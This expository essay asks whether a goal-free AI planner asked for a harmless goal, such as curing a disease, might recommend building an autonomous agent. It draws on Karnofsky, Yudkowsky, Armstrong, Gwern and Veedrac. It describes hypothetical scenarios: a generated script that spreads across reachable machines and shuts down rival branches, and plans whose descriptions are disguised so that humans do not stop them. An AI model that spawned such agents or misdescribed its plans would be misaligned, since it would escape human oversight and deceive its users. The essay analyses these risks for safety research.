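# Autonomous agents as steps in optimal plans for harmless goals

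## Planners, agents and plans

In artificial intelligence, planning means searching for a course of action that would achieve a stated goal, whether that is delivering a parcel or making a medical discovery. Suppose a medical charity asks a very capable planning system to "find the best plan to cure this disease". The system has no laboratory or bank account. It compares possible courses of action, scores each by how likely it is to lead to a cure, and prints the best one it has found.

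The printout could take different forms. It might be a list of experiments: test these forty compounds on these cells, take the best two into animals, then run a clinical trial of a certain size. It might instead describe a research organisation, with a budget, a charter and a list of people to hire, who would decide what to test. Or it might describe an autonomous AI: write this program, connect it to a robotic laboratory and a purchasing account, start it, and let it run the research until there is a cure.

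All of these serve the same harmless goal, but they differ in how many decisions the planning system has already made. A list of experiments contains the decisions, while an organisation or an autonomous AI will make its decisions later, in circumstances nobody has yet seen, and the plan consists mostly of creating it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, are most concerned about capable machines that pursue goals on their own, because a machine that skilfully pursues a slightly wrong goal can do great damage before anyone steps in. In the cure example, a system that only prints out plans, which looks much less troubling, may return instructions for building such a machine.

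### Terms

A *planner* is a system that searches for a course of action that scores well on a stated goal and reports it, without acting itself. For example, the journey planner on a railway's website lists trains for the passenger to take. An *agent* chooses its own actions based on what it observes, in order to bring about some outcome. A robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from a chair leg and carries on until it has covered the floor is a simple agent. The *executor* is whoever or whatever carries out a plan, such as a cook following a recipe. It can be a person, an organisation, a program or an AI agent.

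A *subagent* is an agent that another system creates or starts to do part or all of its task, much as a builder hires an electrician. A *successor* is an agent that a system builds to take over its whole task, in the way a shopkeeper might train a manager to run the shop and then retire. An *agent-building plan* is a plan with at least one step that creates or starts an autonomous agent.

*Optimisation pressure* is a measure of how far a search goes towards the best-scoring option available. A traveller who takes the cheapest of the first five air fares on the screen applies very little. One who has a program compare every combination of airport, date and airline applies a lot, and may end up with a remarkably low fare that includes a night on a bench in a third country. The program has found the cheapest fare, but the traveller did not specify that the journey should avoid overnight waits.

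Of these words, "agent" varies most in usage. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that AI agents have no standard definition and defines them as language models with access to tools. At each step, the model either calls a tool or replies in text, and the tool's output feeds into later decisions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) requires that a system perceive its environment, keep track of its state between turns, form and execute goal-directed plans, and change its environment through tools or messages to other agents. Both definitions tie agents to language models, which suits current products but is too narrow for the cure example, where the plan might call for any kind of agent. The loop from observation to next action still applies there.

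*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety known as the Columbia Convening, treats agency as a matter of degree. In its account, the degree depends partly on whether a system acts autonomously on a user's behalf and whether it uses tools or breaks goals into subgoals. A script that reorders chemicals when the stock runs low is barely an agent, while a program that decides for ten years which hypotheses a laboratory will pursue is fully one. The cure example is worrying because of agents closer to the second kind.

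### Karnofsky's "tool" AI

The best-known argument for separating planning from acting comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. As Karnofsky summarised its position, the institute expected a machine far more intelligent than humans that nobody could stop and that would act to maximise a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score), so everything depended on giving it a benign function. Karnofsky objected that the institute had overlooked the simpler option of building a "tool" instead of an agent.

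On his account, both kinds of program first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A. The tool instead summarises the calculation for its user: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also give a high value of P.

The design appeared a year before the critique, in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited phone call and series of emails between Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. It contains a pseudo-code sketch of what Karnofsky called a "Google Maps AGI". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches or exceeds people across all intellectual tasks.) The program turns the user's request into a scoring function U. For each action a in a fixed list, it predicts the outcome f(a, D) from a fixed body of data D, computes the score U(f(a, D)), and keeps a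 if the score beats the best so far. The last line of the program reports the highest-scoring action. If that line carried out the action instead, the program would be an agent. The emails therefore already contain the substance of the distinction that *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) credits the 2012 critique with introducing.

The model for this proposal was the route finder in Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The software does not drive the car, and a driver who dislikes the route can change a setting, ask again or ignore the advice. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way or could easily be made to. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its top answers with a score beside each. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*,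 which goes on to attack the proposal, gives a medical example of the same division of labour, in which an AI sorts chemical structures into likely and unlikely drugs, and doctors run the trials and decide what to give patients.

This seemed to remove the danger because neither step of the tool's program is an order to make P as large as possible. An agent's program amounts to such an order, so anything that raises P counts in an action's favour, including misleading the people in charge. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe the tool as wanting anything, and saw no reason to expect deceptive summaries from it. The tool might still misread a question and rank a terrible action first, but it would only display the action, and a person could reject it and rephrase the question. This chance of correction was much of the attraction for Karnofsky, who distrusted complex plans that run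 without feedback. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute ever switched on a superhuman agent, even after a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety.

One immediate doubt was that a system may need new data to score plans well, and gathering data is already a way of acting on the world. Karnofsky replied that the tool takes its data as given, and if collecting more would help, its report includes that recommendation and the reasons for it. Another doubt was about systems that improve their own code, which many people expected to become agents. Karnofsky thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool.

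In the emails, Karnofsky agreed that such a machine would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, since it would help that user get whatever he or she wanted. He claimed only that it would be safe with well-meaning users who accepted checks on themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) disputed that a "planning Oracle" would be as safe as it sounds, and Karnofsky's comment under it gives the most careful version of the procedure. A program computes the best policy (a rule giving the next action for each history of observations), prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but contains no code for carrying it out. People study the printout and adjust the program until the policy looks safe. They then implement it by other means, so the planner and the executor, in the terms above, are separate, with a human judgement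 between them.

Engineers now build something like this into ordinary products. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes systems in which a model first drafts a plan with blanks for the results of each tool call, so that a supervisor can check the plan, estimate its cost and approve it before any step affects anything outside the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that must stay honest and free of goals, inside a larger system where a separate component runs searches and looks things up under explicit, audited rules. The idea has also become a political programme, with *Keep The Future Human* arguing that "Tool AI" could supply almost everything people want from AI without AGI.

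Late in the 2011 exchange, Karnofsky said that no function in the pseudo-code could involve rewriting itself or building another AGI. He added, "Sure it could *suggest* these actions, but not execute them." Tallinn had doubts about this. He wrote that Karnofsky's picture held only if it was very unlikely that anyone would use the machine, by accident or on purpose, to create another AGI. Karnofsky answered that people were unlikely to do so if it was unsafe, and attributed the disagreement to differing intuitions.

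When the charity's planner returns a list of experiments, separating planning from acting works as Karnofsky described: people read the list, carry out a step, look at the result and stop if they dislike it. When the planner returns the design of an autonomous AI, it still hasn't executed anything, and a person still has to approve the plan and start the program, but that program is an agent. If the tool's report may itself amount to "build an agent", it is unclear what the separation has achieved.

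### Three ways agents come about

One reader of *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprinted this part of the critique, replied only, "Tools can be used to build agents." That is true, but the remedy depends on where the agent comes from, which the reply doesn't specify.

Most agents exist because developers set out to build them. The economic reason, according to Gwern, is that people want the job done, and advice on how to do it is a poor substitute. Human approval also takes time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading program, then improving the program can at most double the overall speed, and a competitor who removes the overseer will win. Karnofsky had expected tools to be the "default picture of how AGI will work", which has turned out poorly as a forecast of what developers would choose. The OECD's *What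 agentic AI is and does* reports survey data from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which nearly half of respondents used AI agents or planned to. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the growing deployment and capability of autonomous agents among the main changes in AI risk over the previous year. Karnofsky had also guessed that experts were unworried about AI because they had something like the tool-agent distinction in mind. He gave up that guess in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), having concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

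Training can also produce an agent that nobody asked for. For example, a model trained to predict text may turn out to behave like an agent in some circumstances. Gwern considered this a mostly theoretical concern until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, proved able to imitate agents convincingly. Some also suspect that any sufficiently powerful search already amounts to having a goal. Participants in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a reading-group discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, took this to be Bostrom's argument and disagreed about it. One of them was fairly sure that no agent would emerge inside a general-purpose constraint solver while it ran. If an agent does arise in training, it is inside the planner, and Karnofsky's description of the planner as a mere calculation is false. The remedy would be to train or inspect the planner differently.

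A plan can include building an agent even if nobody asked for one and the planner has no aims of its own. The charity wanted only a cure, and its planner may be exactly what Karnofsky described, a calculation with no aims beyond the request. The agent enters as a step in a plan that scored well. *Tools versus agents* (Stuart Armstrong, 2012) gives the example "create an AI with these motivations". Somebody still has to carry out that step, so in that sense a developer builds this agent too. But the search selected the agent as the means to the end, and the person who acts on the plan may understand the reasons only as far as the report explains them. This route from a harmless request through an optimal plan to an autonomous agent tests Karnofsky's separation, because an inspector could check every line of the charity's planner and find no goal except the one the charity typed in, even though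 the resulting plan includes a step that starts an agent.

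## How a system that only proposes plans could propose an agent

The argument that a planner with no aims of its own could recommend an agent rests on six premises.

1. The planner scores each candidate plan by how likely it is to achieve the stated goal if someone carries it out, and reports the plan with the highest score.
2. Some of the candidates contain a step that creates or starts an autonomous agent, and such a step does not in itself lower a plan's score.
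3. For some hard tasks, the best agent-building plan is more likely to succeed than any plan without an agent in it.
4. The planner's search is strong enough to find a plan of this kind.
5. Someone carries out the plan.
6. The planner's own limits, such as having no goals or no internet connection, need not apply to the agent that the plan creates.

If the first four premises hold, a charity that asks for a cure gets instructions for building an agent. Once someone follows the instructions, the agent is a running program, and by the sixth premise it may be dangerous even if the planner was not.

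The first four premises amount to comparing two numbers. Let S(π) be the probability that plan π achieves the goal if carried out, A the set of candidate plans that build an agent, and N the rest. The planner recommends an agent whenever the highest S in A exceeds the highest S in N, however small the difference. Suppose the best list of experiments has a 20% chance of producing a cure, the best research organisation 39%, and the best autonomous AI 40%. The planner recommends the autonomous AI. Most people at the charity would gladly give up one percentage point to avoid starting a powerful machine they do not understand, but they asked only for the plan most likely to work, and S does not account for that preference. Karnofsky's tool would also list the runners-up, so the charity could still choose the research organisation if someone there saw a reason to.

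### Searches that write programs

The designers of Karnofsky's planner could perhaps leave agents off its fixed list of actions. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* argues that a planner for hard problems would not work through a complete list. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky would begin designing a route finder with A* search, a standard method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to explore the most promising partial routes first. If that proved too slow, he would next try weighted A*, which relies more heavily on the estimate and usually finishes sooner. It guarantees only that the route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest one, so the route the driver sees depends partly on the algorithm. For general problems, Yudkowsky expected at best a good answer, which would depend on both the scoring function and the kinds of answer the search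 could reach in the time it had.

This could help or hurt the argument. If agent-building plans are rare and intricate, a real search may miss them and return a decent list of experiments. But some are very short. "Start a copy of this program and give it the following goal" takes one line, and a search might find it long before it assembles a good series of experiments, even if the experiments would score higher.

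Yudkowsky also used the Rubik's Cube to illustrate what a planner would need to beat people at planning. Karnofsky had imagined a planner with roughly human-quality prediction running on better hardware. Yudkowsky argued that to improve on humanity's solutions to the cube, a planner would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Anyone can work out where a given sequence of turns leads, but there is no perfect way to measure how many turns separate two positions. According to Yudkowsky, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They studied the structure of the puzzle, invented an algorithm and ran it on a cluster of computers, because nobody could have found those solutions by intuition.

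A cube solver takes in a position, returns some moves and stops, so it is not an agent in any worrying sense. But a planner capable of finding a cure will have to consider plans that begin "write a program that does the following", and some of those programs will be agents. A rule against all new programs would exclude harmless programs like the cube solver as well as the agents.

### The planner as a resource

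Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) gives a reason to expect agent-building plans to rank highest. A useful plan has to stay within the means of whoever controls the planner, including their money, energy and social influence, and the best plans make the most of those means, which include the planner itself. If the planner can design a programme of medical research, it may well be the best researcher the charity has, and a plan that leaves it idle after printing a page wastes it. Armstrong concluded that for almost any goal the best plan would be to turn the planner into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the planner gets cleverer.

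A plan could create an agent without saying so openly. It might include copying the planner's software into an agent as one step in a long, complicated plan. It might also lead people to consult the planner often and always follow its advice. The planner and its users would then together do what an agent does, even though nobody had written a new program. Armstrong had argued in *Tools versus agents* that nearly any plan works better if the planner supervises it, so plans that bring people back for more advice will tend to rank higher.

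One commenter on the 2014 post gave an example of a planner that counts itself among the available resources. A machine has two modules, each for a different type of problem. Its owner asks for the cheapest solution to a problem of the first type. That solution includes selling the second module on eBay, because the proceeds reduce the total cost. The owner may need that module later, but did not say so in the request.

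A route finder could not produce either plan, because its model of the world contains roads and traffic but no route finders. Armstrong's argument requires a planner whose model includes AI systems, and preferably itself. In a reply under the 2014 post, a defender of the argument said that it is easy to construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan is to become an agent, but that working out how far it applies to real systems was a much longer project.

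Another commenter argued that a good planner would prefer to build more tools and make sure they obeyed, because agents are harder to predict than tools, even for other AIs. The reply was that a planner could design a version of itself that was obedient to one particular goal. A stronger reply is that, under the planner's scoring, an agent's unpredictability lowers S only where it makes a cure less likely. If the agent is sure to find the cure but might do almost anything else along the way, S is unaffected.

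In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a tool may need extremely powerful internal search and planning to substitute for a superintelligent agent. A powerful search for anything that meets a formal criterion can return a solution, such as a plan to build an agent, that meets the criterion in an unintended and dangerous way. The planning inside the search might also find dangerous ways of conducting the search, so harm could begin before there is a plan to read. Bostrom concluded, counterintuitively, that it might be better to build an agent openly, because the programmers could then see more easily which criteria would determine what it did.

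Gwern quotes Bostrom's remark that dangerously "creative" plans come into view once the software is capable enough, and argues the converse, that to get a tool that capable, its makers must let such plans come into view. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep the useful part of a planner's search and discard the rest.

The main argument in Gwern's essay concerns what developers will choose to build. The essay describes the drawbacks of waiting for human approval and the history of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and people who were not grandmasters picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from exploiting the humans' mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

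Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn and reason. An agent can select the data it trains on, decide how much computing to use on a question, or look something up in an outside database. The best agent will also at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave like a tool.

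The proof works because adding options never lowers a maximum. Likewise, letting a planner consider plans that build agents cannot make its best available plan worse. Whether it makes the best plan better depends on whether agents have the advantages Gwern describes. If they do, an accurate planner will predict those advantages and give higher scores to plans that use agents. The essay therefore supports the third premise, although Gwern wrote it to predict the behaviour of markets and armies.

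### The paperclip script

Armstrong and Bostrom had very powerful planners in mind. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by a forum author called Veedrac, asks whether a much more restricted system could produce an agent. It is a story in which the reader has built a language model with better intuition than any human ever, and has six reasons to think it safe.

The model has no wants, because training never rewarded it for gathering resources or improving itself. It does not plan, and each pass through its network amounts to about ten seconds of human thought. Its ideas are never too advanced for people to check, because nothing it works out carries over from one use to the next. It has no concept of itself as a particular machine in the real world and lacks detailed knowledge of its situation, including the date. It is a collection of specialised tricks and memorised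 facts, with no central engine for general reasoning.

The builder asks the model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online and names two shops. When the builder asks for a better way, the model returns a short shell script, a list of commands for the computer to run. The script queries the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. It then queries the model separately for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

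None of the six limits prevented this answer. It required only the fact that language models can write simple programs and a rough estimate that such a script could work. The model's only evidence of what it was came from the opening line of the prompt, which described a conversation with a language model. It had no access to the real command for calling itself, so it made up a plausible one. Unlike Armstrong's planner, Veedrac's model does not have to recognise itself as a resource and needs only the common knowledge that such resources exist.

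The story departs from the six premises in one respect. Veedrac says explicitly that search happens only during training and, later, as a result of what the model writes. The model produces the sort of answer that training has made it good at producing, in this case a program, without comparing thousands of plans by their chances of success. If the story is plausible, the danger does not require a planner that literally ranks plans, so a developer cannot rule out the danger by pointing out that a language model doesn't rank them.

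Veedrac calls the script an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. The term is generous, since the script goes through its list once and never checks the results. The builder, who has read about AI safety, does not run the script. The story then describes what would have happened if the builder had run it.

The script might have crashed because one wrong assumption in one piece of code broke the rest. It might have been a nuisance, placing a dozen orders or sending thousands of emails. Or one of its many separate queries might have returned the observation that the pieces were badly coordinated, with a suggestion to measure the time remaining and pass the figure on to later tasks. The original script is fixed, so the code for this has to create an altered copy of it. Later queries return further alterations. The programs multiply across every machine reachable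 using the computer's command history. One branch begins to store its results in a database, becomes better organised than the others and shuts them down. By then the system is improving itself in order to make paperclips, but the model that answers its queries has not changed.

One reader asked how a branch could shut down its siblings. The answer was that all the branches would run with the same permissions, so an ordinary command would do it. Another reader doubted that a model with no conception of itself could consider its role in a larger system. Veedrac answered that earlier queries would have written prompts describing that system, and the model would only have to continue the text sensibly. These answers show that the sequence is possible. It still needs a long run of working code from a system that the story describes as unreliable, although Veedrac points out that only one branch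 has to survive.

### Whether anyone would carry out the plan

Veedrac accepts that the builder's refusal to run the script counts in favour of systems that are not agents, since an agent might have tried to change the builder's mind. One commenter was less reassured and expected somebody to build a tool that would run such code at the press of a button. Tool-using language models are now ordinary products, and they already work in much this way.

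Even when people read the plan first, they may not be able to judge it. A plan to "cure the disease" has to be broken down into actions that somebody can perform. *Tools versus agents* suggests that these would look like "implement this algorithm" or "fund that research lab", and eventually like a sequence of commands to type. Yudkowsky gives the example of a planner that recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer. The planner can show its calculation, but people cannot confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Gwern adds that the more people trust such a system, the less they will check.

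There is also a dispute over whether the system would describe such a plan honestly. One commenter under *Tools want to become agents* saw no reason for it to hide anything, arguing that a single-minded system asked for the most efficient way to cure cancer might well answer that its owners should remove its restrictions and tell it to cure cancer, and that a secret scheme would be less efficient. The reply compared two versions of a plan that turns the planner into an agent and gives it resources. The first is described openly, and the second is described as a way to give everyone a hug and a pony. People who begin the first version will realise what they are doing and stop, so the second is more likely to succeed and ranks higher, even without any intention to deceive.

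The reply depends on two assumptions, that the description is part of what the planner optimises and that interference by alarmed humans counts against a plan. A planner could instead score each plan as if people will carry out every step, and write the summary by a separate procedure. Disguising the agent would then not improve a plan's score, and the charity would get an honest recommendation to build an agent. Yudkowsky retells, in simplified form, an example by a commenter named Viliam_Bur that shows the danger of optimising the description. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports, with 99.999% confidence, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The system chose its report for the effect on the reader, so the report is already an action.

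### Optimisation or agency

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* states its conclusion in its title, and people were still citing that conclusion in forum discussions of agency in June 2026. Veedrac holds that agency puts power to use but is not its source. A dog has goals and tries to achieve them, but being an agent does not make it dangerous. A nuclear weapon is the product of a great deal of optimisation, though it is not an agent. In the story, the agent is a few clumsy scripts, and all the intelligence is in the model they query.

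On this view, agents appear in the answers because they are the most convenient way to have a large effect. One commenter said agents are useful because they are versatile, since an agent can respond to a wide range of circumstances and still achieve its goal. If some other technology were equally versatile, a strong search would find that instead, and the danger would be much the same. Veedrac mostly agreed, and the post gives an example that involves no agent, so a ban on agents would not prevent it. In the example, people decide to build a paperclip factory themselves and ask the model only for advice. The best advice leads them to self-replicating nanotechnology that is entirely under their control, and a short string of instructions to one machine could then kill everyone.

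*Agents are dangerous* takes nearly the opposite position. It accepts that optimisation can be dangerous but argues that agents are more likely to be, because an agent with a general-purpose search, unlike a bomb, can optimise anything its world model covers and can give itself more optimisation power. A commenter on Veedrac's post thought that agency and optimisation power are clearly not independent under any reasonable definitions. Another attributed to Yudkowsky the view that agency and coherent optimisation are the same thing. Veedrac replied that a line of best fit is optimal but does no optimising.

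That reply shows that the words mean different things, but the story raises a problem for the larger claim. At the start, the model can think for ten seconds and remembers nothing afterwards, but by the end the system around it keeps records, corrects its own errors and takes over other machines. The model is no cleverer, so the difference must come from the agent, the loop of programs that keeps querying it. Reading the plan may therefore give the charity a poor idea of what the agent will be able to do, because the agent keeps searching after the planner has stopped.

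### Objections from the comment threads

Some of the sharpest criticism came from a reader who thought that most highly optimised things are harmless. Suppose someone wants to know the length of a piece of wood to the nearest atom. The equipment needed to measure it might be dangerous, but the result is a number on a piece of paper. Veedrac agreed that the number is safe, and explained that this is because the question is narrow. The answer can only be a length, which leaves very little room for optimisation. A request for the shortest program that would get the wood measured has the same purpose, but the answer could be almost anything. A dumpling of exactly one kilogram is harmless, while a baseball optimised without limit for speed would end the world. Another reader suggested that extremes tend to be harmful because human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow ranges, such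 as the proportion of oxygen in the air, and pushing one quantity to an extreme usually disturbs others.

The exchange suggests that whether a planner could propose an agent depends partly on the range of answers it can give. If the charity's planner can only choose among forty compounds, it will not return an agent, however strongly it optimises. A planner that can return any course of action could propose one, but that range would also make it useful for a disease that the forty compounds do not cure.

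Another objection is that people could tell the system to do a finite task and stop. One commenter on *Tools want to become agents* argued that a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would not create an agent devoted to paperclips, because that agent would carry on and so disobey the instruction. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" ends the planner's calculation without restricting what the plan contains. This is right about the planner, which in the cure example stops as soon as it has printed the page. The objector is also right that an agent that never stops doesn't fit a finite request well. But an agent that shuts down once there are a million paperclips, or a cure, is still an agent until then and may do a good deal of harm before it stops.

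The same commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, and another reader claimed to have set a safely limited goal every time they used it. A reply said this worked because Google had limited the possible answers to road journeys in advance, and that Maps had still sent drivers into water and across airport tarmac. The objector thought that a machine with a human-level grasp of language would supply the missing context itself. That may be true of what the words mean, but in the cure example the planner can understand the request perfectly and still find that an agent is the most likely way to satisfy it.

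One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a system able to devise a plan for turning itself into an agent must already be an agent. The reply was that the system might just be listing plans in order of quality, as any tool does, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top. A planner that prints a list and halts is not an agent in the ordinary sense. If it did count as one, Karnofsky's proposal would have failed even earlier, because the planner would have been an agent from the start.

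A critic of Veedrac objected to the picture of planning first and acting afterwards. People also have to think while they carry out a plan, the critic wrote, so it is misleading to treat agency as something that enters only at execution. According to *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a comment on Karnofsky's 2012 critique, Karnofsky's one-line distinction between the two assumes that producing a plan can always be separated from displaying it and from executing it. Veedrac's critic accepted something like this as true in the limit of perfect planning, but thought it very confusing as a guide to realistic systems. Veedrac answered that the model in the story produces its actions one step at a time, on demand, and that working out a good next action from past observations is different from being the agent that performs it.

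The critic's point weakens Karnofsky's separation more than it weakens the argument against it. If a hard task requires thinking along the way, no planner can list every step in advance. It can at best specify who or what will do the thinking later, and a capable agent is an obvious candidate.

The same critic complained that Veedrac's post reads "more like a story than an argument", with elaborate explanations built around an intuition. The critic later admitted to not reading it very carefully, but kept the objection. A story can show that something is possible, and this one describes a system that has six reassuring limits and still writes the beginnings of an agent. It gives much less support to the claim that an agent would be the better plan. Paperclips ordered from a shop today could well arrive tomorrow, while the script might place the same order twelve times or crash. Veedrac gives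 no reason to think the script would bring in more paperclips than the shop, and for an errand this simple it probably would not.

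## Why uncertain tasks favour an executor that can adapt

When a task is uncertain, a plan has an advantage if it leaves some decisions until more is known, and one way to do this is to give those decisions to an agent. A shop can promise paperclips by tomorrow because it has filled the same order thousands of times, but nobody can promise the medical charity a cure that way. Researchers do not know what their experiments will show, and what they should do in the second year of a programme depends on what they find in the first.

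### Fixed plans and policies

A *fixed plan* is a list of steps set in advance that stays the same whatever happens. A *policy* makes each step depend on the observations so far. "Bake for forty minutes" is a fixed plan, while "bake until a skewer comes out clean" is a policy.

Control engineers call fixed plans "open-loop". Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, define them as policies whose actions are the same for every history. A fixed plan is therefore a policy that ignores what it observes. Let Π be the set of all policies, F the fixed plans among them, and S again the probability of reaching the goal. Since F lies inside Π,

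max S(π) over Π ≥ max S(π) over F.

Gwern's proof that the best agent can match the best tool uses the same reasoning. The proof covers only the best policy, so an executor that misreads its results may well do worse than a good list.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof of a closely related theorem, which I. J. Good published in 1967 and Frank Ramsey had sketched in the 1920s. Suppose a decision-maker must choose one of several acts and can first run a free experiment. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected value of act j given that result. Choosing without the experiment is worth maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j), because one act has to serve for every result. Running the experiment first is worth Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j), because each result can have its own best act. Running it first is never worth less, and it is worth more if the result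 might change the choice.

The proof assumes that the experiment takes no time or resources, that it leaves the situation as it was, and that the decision-maker will respond sensibly to the result. Skyrms illustrates a failure of the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false. They advise making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and argue that looking at the evidence is rational only as a way of doing that.

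Gathering information in medical research usually requires time or resources. A trial takes years, and a biopsy uses up tissue. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple case of this kind, in which a controller steers one fluctuating quantity and gets a clearer reading the harder it pushes. When the readings carry very little information, the best policy's advantage over the best fixed plan stays bounded, however long the task runs. When they carry enough, this advantage grows in proportion to the length of the task.

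There is also a middle range where the advantage depends on acting to gain information. A common method treats the current best estimate as true. When the estimate is near zero, this method hardly pushes, so it learns little and gains only a bounded amount over a fixed plan. A controller that occasionally pushes just to get a reading does much better. For the charity, this suggests a good policy might spend money on an experiment that cannot produce a cure but makes later choices easier.

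### A cure in ten stages

An invented example shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a cure programme has ten stages. At each stage the researchers see one of three equally likely results and must choose one of three responses. Only one response is right, and any wrong response ruins the programme. The right response depends on all the results so far, and until the latest result comes in, each response is equally likely to be right.

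A fixed plan has to commit to all ten responses at the start, so it succeeds with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. An executor that reads each result and responds correctly 95% of the time succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The executor's advantage over the fixed plan depends on how unpredictable the results are. If the planner could predict the right response at each stage with 80% confidence, the fixed plan would succeed about 11% of the time. At 95% confidence it would do as well as the executor. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves, as its main theorem, that each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce uncertainty about the system by at most one bit more than open-loop control can. In the ten-stage programme, seeing which of three equally likely results has occurred can at most triple the chance of a right response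 at each stage, which over ten stages is just enough to raise the chance of success from 1 in 59,049 to certainty.

So far the example calls for a policy, which could be printed as a table with a row for every history. There are three possible histories at the first stage, nine at the second and 3¹⁰ at the last, for a total of 88,572 rows. At fifty rows to a page, the table would fill about 1,770 pages. Karnofsky's proposal relied on people studying the printed policy, and few people would study one this long. A program that works out the response from the results might fit on one page.

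The program is shorter than the table but no more likely to succeed. If the planner filled in the table by running the program on every history, the two would give identical answers, and the charity could at least check some of the table's rows before starting. The program's advantage is that it is easier to propose during the search for a plan, since it takes one page of code and the table takes 88,572 entries. With twenty stages, the table would have more than five billion rows, too many for a planner to print usefully.

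If the right response at each stage depends only on the latest result, a task with ten stages and three possible results per stage needs a table of only 30 entries. A technician following that table is as likely to succeed as any agent could be, so the plan needs no agent besides the technician. Uncertainty still favours an executor that responds to what happens, but that executor can be as simple as a thermostat.

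### When a table is not enough

A table of instructions grows as the next step depends on more of the past, but a task can require memory without requiring much thought. The rule "switch compounds after the third failure" depends on the history but fits on one line. The table becomes unmanageable when no short summary of the past is enough to choose the next step.

Results that nobody anticipated are harder to handle, because a table has no row for them. Suppose half of the charity's tests suddenly fail, and the cause might be the drug or a supplier's new reagent. The executor has to work out which explanation is likelier and choose experiments accordingly. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a formal method for problems like this (a POMDP is a model of decisions made with incomplete observations). The method plans using probabilities that it updates as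 it goes, covering both the state of the world and which version of the world's rules currently applies.

Small errors also add up over a long programme. An executor that gets each stage right 95% of the time completes fifty stages without a mistake only about 8% of the time. If it can notice a mistake and try once more with the same odds, its chance of success rises to 99.75% at each stage and about 88% over all fifty. Checking and repairing work therefore matters a lot in a long task, and an executor can't do it by following a list.

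Fixed plans are even weaker against opponents. A list of chess moves fails at the first unexpected reply, and a rival who learns the charity's bidding schedule can outbid it each time. A fixed schedule of drug doses can fail in much the same way when a tumour evolves resistance, even though the tumour has no strategy.

These features all favour a program that plans as it goes, but the program need not be a general-purpose agent. *A comparison of control strategies applied to a pricing problem in retail* (2017) examined a program that can only set prices. It chooses a price, waits, and then solves the pricing problem again for all the remaining time, using the latest information about uncertainty. Its profits were an order of magnitude closer to the optimal policy's than those of a simpler method that took less account of uncertainty, but it needed much more computation.

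### Planning to plan better

The forum post *P₂B* offers a broader reason to expect plans to contain agents. Its title is a recursive acronym for "Plan to P₂B Better". The post counts carrying out a plan as part of planning, so its "planners" are what Karnofsky would call agents. It proposes the maxim "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal", and argues that the familiar convergent instrumental goals are all special cases of it. (These are steps, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, that help with almost any final goal.)

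One can follow the maxim by improving existing planners (for example, with new data or faster algorithms), giving them better options (such as more money), or making more planners with the same goal. The post's examples of making more planners include acquiring "delegates and subordinates" and building successors.

The post describes such steps as passing the buck. If no obvious action achieves the goal, a planner can hand the problem to something closer to achieving it, usually its own future self. For example, a person walking through a building looks up from a phone to see where the door handle is, and is then better placed to reach for it. Waiting for an experimental result before choosing the next experiment also hands the problem to a future self, while building a subagent hands it to another agent. If this is right, plans that build agents are an ordinary extension of something nearly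 every good plan does.

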